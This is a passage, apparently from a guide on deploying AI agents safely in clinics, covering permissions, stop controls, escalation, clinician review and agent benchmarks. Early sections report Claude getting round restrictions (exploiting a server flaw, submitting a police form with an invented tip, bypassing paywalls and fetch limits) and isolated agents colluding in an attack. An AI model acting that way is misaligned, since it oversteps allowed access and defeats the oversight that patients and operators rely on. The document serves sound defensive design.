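Telling the model "Never change a dose" is the simplest way to impose these limits, and it would probably work nearly every time. It can fail because the instruction is only part of the text that influences what the model does, and it can conflict with the goal of finishing the task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve their objectives.

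Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published examples in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour:

- Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It reached data that a website had restricted with an access token or a fee.
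- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Claude filled in a sensitive police department form with an invented tip.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Rijo notes that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so nobody can use the report to estimate how often a clinical agent would do something similar. The report does show that a model can respond to a barrier by looking for another route. Suppose the potassium agent tries to book a test for today and finds no free slots. A nurse would phone the laboratory, but the agent might cancel someone else's appointment if the software allowed it.

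Several of the barriers that Claude got around were technical, so a limit in software can also fail if the software leaves another way through. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. After a similar incident, a clinic should likewise remove the agent's access to whatever it misused, rather than only rewording its instructions.

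### Enforcing the limits outside the model

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading rules out the potassium agent, because it uses health records. But the advice covers all kinds of organisation, and a clinic may reasonably decide that faster follow-up of dangerous results justifies the risk. The clinic should then give the agent as little access as possible.

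Limiting what an agent can do starts with giving it its own account. If the agent logs in as a doctor, it can do everything she can, including sign orders, and the log will show her name beside its mistakes. Letting an agent use a doctor's login is most tempting with computer-use agents, which operate the same screens as the staff. If the agent has its own account, administrators can give it fewer rights than any doctor and block its access without blocking hers. The log should also link each order to the person who approved it.

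Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology are looking for standard ways to identify AI agents and control what they may do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how systems can tell agents from people, link an agent's action to a person's approval and cancel an agent's digital keys. The project is still collecting comments, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), so clinics can't yet require vendors to follow its finished guidance.

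The agent's account should have only the access its task requires, a rule that security specialists call least privilege. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply this rule when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It is easier to apply to the potassium agent because its pathway fixes most of the inputs and actions in advance. When the agent has to search for something unusual, such as an old transplant letter, the software can give it read-only access to this patient's whole chart until the run ends.

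Write access needs more care. Some record systems grant rights over prescriptions as a whole, so an account that can create a draft prescription can also make it active. In these systems, the network should put a small program between the agent and the record that rejects every status except "draft".

The agent should also have only the tools on an approved list. A list of banned tools is weaker, because somebody has to think of every dangerous tool beforehand. General-purpose tools are the hardest to control. An agent without a messaging tool may still be able to message a patient if it has a web browser and access to the patient portal. The potassium agent doesn't need a browser, so it shouldn't have one.

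The next limits are rules about doses and ranges, which ordinary software applies to every request. If a patient's potassium is high, the software can reject a proposal to raise her spironolactone dose or start a potassium supplement. It can also reject a repeat test scheduled later than the protocol allows.

Limits on volume catch faults that can't be seen in any single request. The agent handles about ten results on a working day, so the network might allow at most 20 bookings a day and one per result. These limits would rarely interrupt normal work. But if a fault made the agent book a test for every patient on its list, the software would stop it after 20 patients instead of several hundred.

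Permissions should also expire, because one granted for a two-week pilot may otherwise still be active years later. In the potassium example, access to a chart ends with the run. The booking permission ends after 90 days or whenever the vendor changes the model, unless the clinical lead renews it. The software should check an agent's permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against checking them only when the agent starts up, because someone could misuse an approval that no longer applies.

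If the clinic has several agents, limits on each one may not be enough. Tsipursky describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared message board during OpenAI's cyber security tests. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found that together the agents reached milestones they probably couldn't have reached individually. A clinic is much more likely to face a simpler version. For example, the potassium agent can't message patients, but it might ask the clinic's appointment agent to do so. The appointment agent's software should block any patient message that a clinician hasn't approved, whichever agent requests it.

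Software should label text from records and messages as untrusted and screen it for embedded instructions before the model reads it. Because screening can fail, the agent's permissions should be narrow enough that following an embedded instruction could at most produce a bad draft or an unneeded booking.

### Stopping the agent

Any nurse or doctor on duty should be able to stop the agent without calling the vendor. The stop control should cut off the agent's tools, because the model might not follow a message asking it to stop. Staff should also be able to turn off only some functions, such as bookings, and keep others, such as drafts.

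Stopping the agent creates a hazard, because new potassium results still arrive. The software should send these results and any unfinished cases to the duty nurse, along with a list of the agent's recent bookings for her to check. The network should practise stopping the agent and handing over its work on an ordinary working day, before an emergency.

Some safeguards should stop the agent automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The potassium network could use a simpler rule. If the software blocks three of the agent's requests in a day, a nurse must approve every booking until someone has found out why the requests were blocked.

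### When the agent must hand over a case

In an escalation, the agent stops and hands the case to a named person. The network should write the rules for this as precisely as the permissions:

| Reason | Rule (invented) | Who takes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous value | Potassium of 6.0 or more, or below 2.5; or 5.5 or more with kidney function down by a quarter since the last test | On-call doctor, by phone |
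| Missing data | A required input fails to load twice | Duty nurse |
| Conflicting data | The medicine list and pharmacy records disagree about a drug that affects potassium | Duty nurse, who phones the patient |
| Outside the intended use | The patient is on dialysis, pregnant or in hospital | Duty nurse |
| Low confidence | The model's score falls below a threshold that the network has tested | The doctor who ordered the test |

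Dinc and Ardic suggest a similar division by urgency for patients on warfarin, a blood thinner. An agent would alert a clinician immediately about critical blood results and schedule borderline ones for review.

The rule about kidney function is for patients like the man with a potassium of 5.7 and failing kidneys, about whom the laboratory wouldn't phone. To apply it, the network must add earlier kidney results to the agent's inputs. The rule will catch only this dangerous pattern, so the network should add rules for others as it discovers them.

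Ordinary software can apply every rule without using the model, except the one on confidence. Models detect many problems themselves, but in the tests of RadOnc-Agent, fixed checks still had to block 44 attempts to proceed without a required input. The model should also have a tool for handing over a case at any time, because no list of rules will cover every reason for doubt.

A handover is finished only when someone accepts it. If the on-call doctor doesn't respond within 15 minutes, the software should phone the next person on the list. The handover note should state what the agent has and hasn't done. Otherwise the doctor may assume that the agent has already booked a repeat test.

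### Using the model's confidence

A model can attach a confidence score to each draft, such as 95%. Dinc and Ardic propose that low scores trigger mandatory review, but they cite no evidence that the scores match how often the model is right. The scores may be unreliable because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond what they know.

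The model's scores are calibrated if about 95% of the drafts it scores at 95% are right, and likewise for other scores. Suppose the network tries the agent on 1,000 old results, and the agent reports at least 95% confidence on 800 of them. If the scores were calibrated, the network would expect at most 40 of those 800 drafts to be wrong, but it finds 80.

The model can also be less accurate on dangerous results than it is on average. If 60 of the 800 confident drafts concern dangerous results and 15 of those are wrong, only 75% of them are correct, although the model's stated confidence is at least 95%. The network needs to check calibration separately for these patients, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

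With these figures, the network can choose a threshold based on measured accuracy rather than the score's stated meaning. It might find that drafts scored at 99% or more are accurate enough, but that only 300 of the 1,000 score that high. Doctors would then get 35 escalations a week instead of 10 with a 95% threshold. No threshold will help if the model gives nearly every draft the same score, whether the draft is right or wrong.

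The agent could instead prepare each recommendation twice, from differently worded requests, and escalate when the two disagree. This check would catch some unstable answers, like those in the Finnish study of breast cancer records. It would miss any mistake the model makes both times, so it can't replace the rules based on the patient's data.

### What limits cost and how to adjust them

Strict limits on the agent create extra work for staff. If 15 of the week's 50 cases go to the duty nurse and each takes ten minutes, she spends two and a half hours on them. If she also has to approve bookings for the other 30 mild results, at two minutes each, that adds an hour. Results that arrive in the evening wait until morning. If one medicine list in ten is out of date, the conflicting-data rule alone could lead to five phone calls a week.

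Staff may work around the limits. A busy doctor might approve 20 proposals without opening them, lend the agent her login or paste a patient's record into a chatbot that the clinic never approved. Tsipursky cites a September 2026 survey of 250 American healthcare leaders in which 72% reported that AI tools or agents were in use without the IT department's formal approval. The figures come from Imprivata, which sells access-control software to hospitals and so benefits from concern about the problem. They also don't show how often strict limits were the cause, since many people find chatbots convenient. Still, if nurses keep avoiding the same limit, the clinic should find out what problems it causes them before disciplining anyone.

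Someone has to review the actions a limit blocked to find out whether the limit is right. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving priority to cases in which a safeguard was triggered or a person refused an action. If the daily booking limit blocks 40 requests over three months, and a nurse judges 38 sensible and the other two harmless duplicates, the network should raise the limit. If a dose rule blocks 40 proposals and 38 were sensible, but the other two would have raised the potassium of patients already in danger, the network should keep the rule. It could look for a narrower rule that still stops those two.

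A limit may be too loose if nurses often cancel the agent's bookings, or if mistakes are found later than the permission table allows for. Dinc and Ardic would also count every breach, even when the outcome is good. If an agent orders a scan outside its permitted scope, its limits have failed, whether or not the patient needed the scan. The network should remove any permission the agent never uses.

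If doctors approve 99% of the agent's dose proposals unchanged, the proposals may be excellent, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. To find out which, a pharmacist who hasn't seen the doctors' decisions should judge a sample of the same cases before the network relaxes the limit.

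## How clinicians review the agent's work

A clinician can review an agent's draft properly only if she has time to read it, can see the facts it is based on, and is free to reject it.

### Time, information and authority

In the potassium example, the agent writes 50 drafts a week, and about four contain a fault if each of its eight steps is right 99% of the time. At two minutes a draft, reviewing all 50 takes 100 minutes a week. A doctor who catches 75% of the faulty drafts lets about one through each week, or 52 a year. If she catches 50%, she lets through 104 a year.

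Suppose the network cuts the review to one minute a draft, and the doctor's catch rate falls from 75% to 50%. Each week she saves 50 minutes but misses one more faulty draft. Many faults are harmless, so the network has to judge whether catching one more is worth 50 minutes of a doctor's time. It surely is worth it for drafts about dangerous results.

Even two minutes per draft may be too little, because the clinician has to compare each draft with the earlier potassium values, the kidney function, the medicine list and any laboratory comment. If each comparison takes 30 seconds, she has no time left to think about what the draft omits. Reviewing all 1,000 results at the same pace would take 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. The network has time for careful review only because the laboratory's fixed limits pick out the 50 abnormal results.

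Clinics often forget to schedule time for clinicians to review the agent's work. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026) call this review a "verification tax" in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* and argue that fluent drafts look finished, which makes errors harder to find. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the business professor Christopher Myers warns that assistive AI could place an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

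Clinicians need the freedom to reject an agent's work as much as they need the time to review it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but if she rejects it, she has to document why, reassure the patient and risk a lawsuit if the tool was right. Agreeing is therefore easier, even when she believes the tool is wrong. A health network can reduce this pressure by making it as quick to reject a draft as to approve it, and by never setting targets for how many drafts a doctor approves.

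### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for half the doctors and, for the other half, inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

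Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained errors. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when the advice was unaltered and 76.1% when it contained errors.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because both groups received sound advice on three of the cases. If the whole adjusted gap came from the other three, the wrong suggestions lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on those cases. The training didn't fully protect the doctors from wrong advice, though untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

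*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice reduced accuracy to well below what people achieved without AI.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

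*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that those further along in their training were also much less prone to automation bias. The residents judged written descriptions instead of images, and 20 participants are too few to establish the size of the effect.

In all these experiments, errors were more common than they should ever be in a clinic. Half of the altered advice in Pakistan was wrong, compared with about 8% of the potassium agent's drafts. Rarer errors are probably harder to catch. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely makes mistakes, and that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias worse.

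*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't. A classification program could barely do better than chance at telling them apart, which suggests that doctors weren't copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But the trial didn't test whether doctors would catch a planted error. Doctors who accepted sound advice, or ignored the chatbot entirely, could have written the same notes.

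### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A reviewer also needs to know how to do the work herself. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. Working without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

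Critics doubt that lost skill explains the drop in detection. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also questions whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits.

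The workload objection is weaker than it looks. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The study didn't count screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the figures suggest. But the suspension may also have changed which patients the doctors saw. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises this problem and notes that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If they inspected it faster after the software arrived, they would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

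A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% without it, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better after using AI than before. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss.

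AI may also change what doctors look for. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses a Japanese study in which doctors' adenoma detection without AI kept improving over three years. However, invasive cancer was found at more than twice the rate without AI as with it. The letter's writers suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. A doctor reviewing an agent's draft could be distracted in the same way, checking every sentence but not noticing that the electrocardiogram is missing.

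The colonoscopy results don't show whether reviewing drafts weakens a doctor's ability to follow up a blood test. The network can guard against this risk with little effort by giving doctors five randomly chosen mild results a week without a draft. Doctors would stay in practice for when someone has to stop the agent, and the network would learn how long the work takes without the agent and how well doctors do it.

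### Is vigilance a weak safeguard?

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that a safety plan that depends on constant vigilance is unreliable because people err. They say designers therefore have to build systems that make vigilance easier. Toro-Tobon and colleagues go further, arguing that putting a clinician "in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't serve as a failsafe while also caring for patients.

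One reply is that a weak safeguard can still be worth having. Without review, about 208 faulty drafts a year would reach the potassium network's patients. A doctor who caught only half of them would stop about 104.

In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the scholar Price proposes giving clinicians clear and limited oversight roles in the short term, supported by training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where clinicians are scarce, because rushed clinics can't provide the careful oversight that current rules rely on.

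Some doctors would remove the reviewer from certain tasks. epocrates reports that Emanuel and colleagues, writing in JAMA in August 2026, think it probable that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, with or without AI, at five cognitive tasks. Where a reviewer remains, they can fail by trusting the agent too little as well as too much. Medical Economics describes algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency appears in roughly 75% of studies of it and is strongest among highly trained experts.

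The experiments support Adler-Milstein and colleagues. They are another reason never to rely on review alone to control a severe hazard, but they don't justify dropping review.

### When physicians reviewed an AI's consultations

Google's study of guardrailed AMIE, a conversational system that interviews patients, gives the most detailed picture of what reviewers do to an AI's work (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The guardrailed version asks about symptoms and history but may not give a patient an individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second agent screens each reply for such advice before the patient sees it.

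After the interview, the system writes a structured note with its diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician then opens the case and sees the full transcript, the note and the message. She can edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. She may review the case hours after the interview, but the patient gets no advice until she approves it.

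The researchers tested this by text chat with patient actors in 60 invented cases. Twenty early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as the agent under the same restrictions. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview, and other physicians rated the results.

AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. Reviewers accepted its message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. This saves time, but a vendor that counted only the interview would greatly overstate the saving.

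According to the raters, the reviewers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and reduced it in 13. The edits tended to worsen the choice of tests but improve the follow-up advice. In 43.3% of cases, the raters thought the reviewer hadn't edited the message appropriately. But the reviewers consistently corrected facts that AMIE had made up.

Some of the apparent damage may come from how the study measured quality. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have had a different purpose for the notes in mind. The reviewers had no special training and couldn't contact the patient themselves. The human groups were doing an unfamiliar job, so their scores are weak evidence of how they perform in a real clinic. The system used an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.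 All the researchers worked for Google or had collaborated with it on the study.

The study still shows why a clinic should count how many good drafts its reviewers spoil. In the potassium example, 46 of the week's 50 drafts have no errors. If a doctor catches three of the four faulty drafts but spoils more than three of the 46 good ones (about 6.5%), she does more harm than good, assuming the errors are equally serious.

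### Who should form a view first

If the doctor reads the agent's proposal before she looks at the record, it may shape her later thinking. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment.

The randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its 70 clinicians gained about as much overall whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

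The two findings are compatible. In this trial, the AI scored about 87% by itself and clinicians without it scored 75%, so deferring to it usually helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order is better for catching them. When clinicians answered first, seeing the AI's opinion improved their decisions in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

The AI's diagnoses could also shift toward the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given her answer, but 3% of the time when it answered first. A clinic that wants an independent second opinion should have the software save the AI's answer before the AI receives the clinician's.

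For the potassium agent, the order in which a doctor sees the evidence and the agent's draft should depend on the decision. She can read a draft message about a mild result straight away. For a proposed change of medicine, the software should first show her the potassium trend, kidney function and medicine list, and ask what she would do. It should show the agent's proposal only after she answers. If ten drafts a week propose such a change and this step adds a minute to each, it adds ten minutes a week to her reviews.

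### What the reviewer sees and has to do

Source links should make checking faster. If the draft includes "potassium 4.6 three months ago", one click should open that laboratory result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, which is a good reason to provide links. The same review reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A fluent paragraph on why spironolactone must be the cause could therefore do more harm than a plain link to the medicine list.

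Links help clinicians check only the claims that the draft makes. The screen should also show a fixed list of what the protocol requires, such as an electrocardiogram for a dangerous result, and mark anything the draft leaves out.

A statement of uncertainty is most useful when the doctor can act on it. If the agent writes "Pharmacy records last updated in March", she knows to check the medicines, which she wouldn't know from "87% confident". However, visible warnings might make her less careful with drafts that have none, so the network should test for this before it relies on them.

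Many systems require a reason only when a doctor rejects a suggestion, which makes it easier to agree. The network could instead require a short reason whenever the doctor approves a change of medicine, such as "potassium rising since spironolactone started". If it required a reason for all 50 drafts, doctors would soon paste in the same words each time. There is little direct evidence on links, warnings and required reasons in clinical agents, so a clinic should treat all three as reasonable guesses and measure whether they help.

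### Nurses and second reviewers

The first reviewer need not be a doctor. Miura and colleagues propose that advanced practice nurses, such as nurse practitioners, check an AI's drafts first and pass the risky ones to physicians. They argue that nurses who coordinate care and educate patients are well placed to spot what a model doesn't know about someone's life. In the potassium example, the network could divide the work like this:

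| Agent's output (invented example) | First reviewer | When a doctor takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Message about a mild result | Nurse practitioner checks it against the record, simplifies the language and adds warning signs | If it implies a new diagnosis or treatment |
| Repeat test for a mild result | Nurse practitioner confirms that it follows the protocol | If the case doesn't fit the protocol |
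| Change of medicine | Nurse practitioner phones the patient and asks what she really takes, including salt substitutes | Always |
| Any draft for a dangerous result | On-call doctor | Immediately, to avoid delay |

The network's version is looser in one respect than the published proposal by Miura and colleagues, which would let only physicians authorise orders. At two minutes a draft, the nurse practitioner spends 90 minutes on the 45 mild results. The doctor spends 30 minutes on the five dangerous results and the ten changes of medicine, instead of 100 minutes on everything. Their combined time is 20 minutes longer than the doctor's was, not counting phone calls.

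Miura and colleagues warn that without protected time, this arrangement only moves the burden from doctors to nurses. They offer no trial data, so the network should measure how many faults its nurses catch before it relies on their checks.

A second reviewer can help, but usually less than if the two reviews were independent. If two people each independently catch 75% of faulty drafts, 13 a year get through, instead of the 52 that get past one reviewer. But someone who knows that a colleague has already approved a draft may barely read it. If the second reviewer catches only a quarter of what the first missed, 39 get through, and the network has paid for another 100 minutes of review a week. The network should reserve second reviews for changes of medicine and hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has made her own.

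### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

Nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss in ordinary work, so the network can plant errors to measure their catch rate. Twice a week, the software takes a good draft for a mild result and changes one thing. It might remove spironolactone from the list of medicines, insert another patient's kidney function or delete the repeat test. The doctors know that the network plants errors but not where. If a doctor approves a planted draft, the software blocks it before it takes effect, tells her at once and shows her the original. For dangerous results, the network should use practice cases outside the live queue, so that a test never delays urgent care.

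Suppose the doctors catch 15 of the first 20 planted errors, or 75%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which means that between about 20 and 100 faulty drafts could get through each year. If the doctors have caught 78 of 104 planted errors after a year, the range narrows to about 66% to 83%.

The network should also count each kind of fault separately. If doctors catch nine of ten wrong doses but only three of ten omissions, the average of 60% hides how many omissions they miss. Listing the required steps on the screen might help them catch more, and the network could test this by planting more omissions.

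Planting faulty drafts raises their number from four to six a week, and doctors who expect a test may read more carefully. If the network stops planting them after the first three months, the catch rate may fall without anyone noticing, so the network should continue for as long as the agent runs.

Managers shouldn't use the results to punish individual doctors, because doctors might then reject good drafts to be safe. The pharmacist's blind check will detect these rejections if it includes drafts that doctors changed or refused. If the catch rate is too low, the network can give reviewers more time or fewer drafts. If that doesn't help, it should withdraw the function.

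## Testing the agent before it reaches patients

Reviewers may miss a quarter or more of the faulty drafts, so before the agent goes live, a clinic should find out how many faulty drafts to expect. In the potassium example, the network has only guessed that each of the agent's eight steps is right 99% of the time. It can measure the actual rate by running the agent on cases whose right answers clinicians already know.

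### What to measure

An agent can do well on any one of these measures and still be dangerous:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Tasks completed ÷ tasks tried | A required check that the agent skipped on the way |
| Step correctness | Correct steps ÷ steps required | Whether the finished draft is usable |
| Harm-weighted errors | Sum of (errors × weight for severity) ÷ cases | Many trivial errors can add up to the same score as one fatal error |
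| Omissions | Required actions left out ÷ required actions | Actions that nobody put on the list |
| Missed escalations | Dangerous cases not escalated ÷ dangerous cases | An agent that escalates everything gets a perfect score |
| Needless escalations | Safe cases escalated ÷ safe cases | An agent that never escalates gets a perfect score |
| Calibration | Group drafts by stated confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size | An agent that gives 92% for every draft, and is right 92% of the time, gives no hint of which drafts are wrong |
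| Consistency | Cases right in all of *k* identical runs ÷ cases | Runs that fail in different ways |
| Group differences | Error rate in one patient group − error rate in another | Groups that the agent serves equally badly |
| Time and cost | Minutes and money per case, including clinicians' time | The slowest cases, if the clinic looks only at the average |

Fan and colleagues found that most studies of medical agents emphasise task accuracy. Researchers assess safety, process reliability and the effect on clinical work less consistently. Vendors will probably do the same, so a buyer has to ask for evidence on those three as well.

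### Tasks in a simulated health record

Clinicians wrote the 300 tasks in *MedAgentBench* (2025), which fall into ten categories. The agent works in a simulated record system that uses the FHIR standard and holds de-identified data from 100 patients. Some tasks resemble the potassium example. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes *MedAgentBench*, the agent may have to adjust a dose of potassium replacement, and it has eight rounds of requests to finish.

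The benchmark's first results, from January 2025, are out of date. None of the 12 models tested then was ready to serve as a highly reliable agent. By July 2026, the healthcare model in *Cura 1T* (2026) scored 94.0%, the strongest general model in the comparison scored 93.7%, and a version of Cura trained only for this benchmark scored 97.3%. GPT-4.1, an older model, had already reached 91% in a revised agent with better instructions, a calculator and a memory that gains a new instruction after each failure.

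Some of this progress comes from practice on the ten kinds of task in the test, so it may not carry over to other kinds. The scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. In November 2026, Ghafouri ran two open models on the original tasks and 15 extra ones, and the benchmark's grader passed fewer than half of the runs (*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, 2026).

A score of 94% is weak evidence that an agent can place orders safely. Only 67 of the 300 tasks require a change to the record, according to *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, so an agent that never changed the record but did everything else correctly would score 78%. Only three of the original tasks require an order for medicine, as Ghafouri notes, so an agent could fail all three and still score 99%.

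MedAgentBench also never carries out an order. Its software checks that the request is in a readable format and then reports success to the agent. For *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent such requests to the record server and found that it would have rejected some of them.

The original grader can also pass a run that is missing a safety check. Ghafouri took 38 correct runs and deleted the laboratory check that should come before the order, and the grader passed all 38. In the potassium example, this would be like passing an agent because it proposed the right change of medicine, even though it never looked at the patient's kidney function.

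Newer benchmarks fix some of these problems. *PhysicianBench* inspects the record after the agent finishes to see what changed. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) logs every request so it can score the agent's path through the record as well as its answer.

These tests are also much harder. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 completed 77.7% of the subtasks on PhysicianBench but only 33.0% of whole tasks. The whole-task figure is a "pass@3" score, which normally gives a model three tries. On a set of administrative tasks, extra healthcare software raised the same model's subtask score from 54.3% to 63.3% but cut the whole tasks completed from 26.7% to 10.5%, so a vendor that reported only subtasks would present the change as an improvement.

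Success also varies widely with the kind of work. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) gave six leading agents one attempt at each of 75 tasks and recorded time and cost as well as success. The agents were good at building prediction models but struggled to find errors in a hospital dataset with more than 800,000 rows. In *Synthetic Hospital*, none of ten models came close to a perfect score on any of the four tasks. Newer models may do better on these tests, but a clinic should still look for results on tasks like its own.

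### Weighing errors by harm

NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests recommendations rather than actions in a patient's record. It has 100 cases and ten variants of each, for a total of 1,100 tasks. The variants change details that shouldn't affect the advice.

Three physicians rated every possible action from 1 to 9. Leaving an action rated 7 or more out of the plan is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is an error of commission. The further the rating is from 5, the more serious the error. Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

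The main score, F1, combines two weighted fractions, precision and recall. Precision is the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the right plan for the woman with the potassium of 6.3 consists of a repeat test today (24 points), an electrocardiogram (24), withholding the spironolactone (8) and advice about diet (1). The agent proposes everything except the electrocardiogram. It finds three of the four actions but only 33 of the 57 points, so its recall is 58%. Its precision is 100%, and its F1 score is 73%.

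Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of models. The weights don't estimate how much worse a severe harm is than a mild one, so a clinic should also count severe errors separately. In tests up to June 2026, tools that search medical references before answering did better as a group than the best general models.

In November 2026, the medical publisher Medscape announced a score of 88.6% for its Clarus model on a second version of NOHARM, compared with 86.2% for the nearest rival. The figures come from the vendor's own press release, which doesn't include a rate of severe errors, so a buyer can't tell from the score how many patients would be at risk.

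NOHARM may somewhat overstate the share of severe errors that are omissions, because its automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. But *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. It scored harm by omission and harm by commission separately in six models, and the omission scores were higher in all six. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. A test that checks only for wrong statements would rate such a model as nearly harmless.

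### Missed and needless escalations

An agent can avoid missing dangerous cases by escalating nearly everything, so a test should also include cases that don't need escalation. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* ranks models on 900 invented patients, of whom 640 need prompt attention and 260 don't. Cortico sells clinical software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

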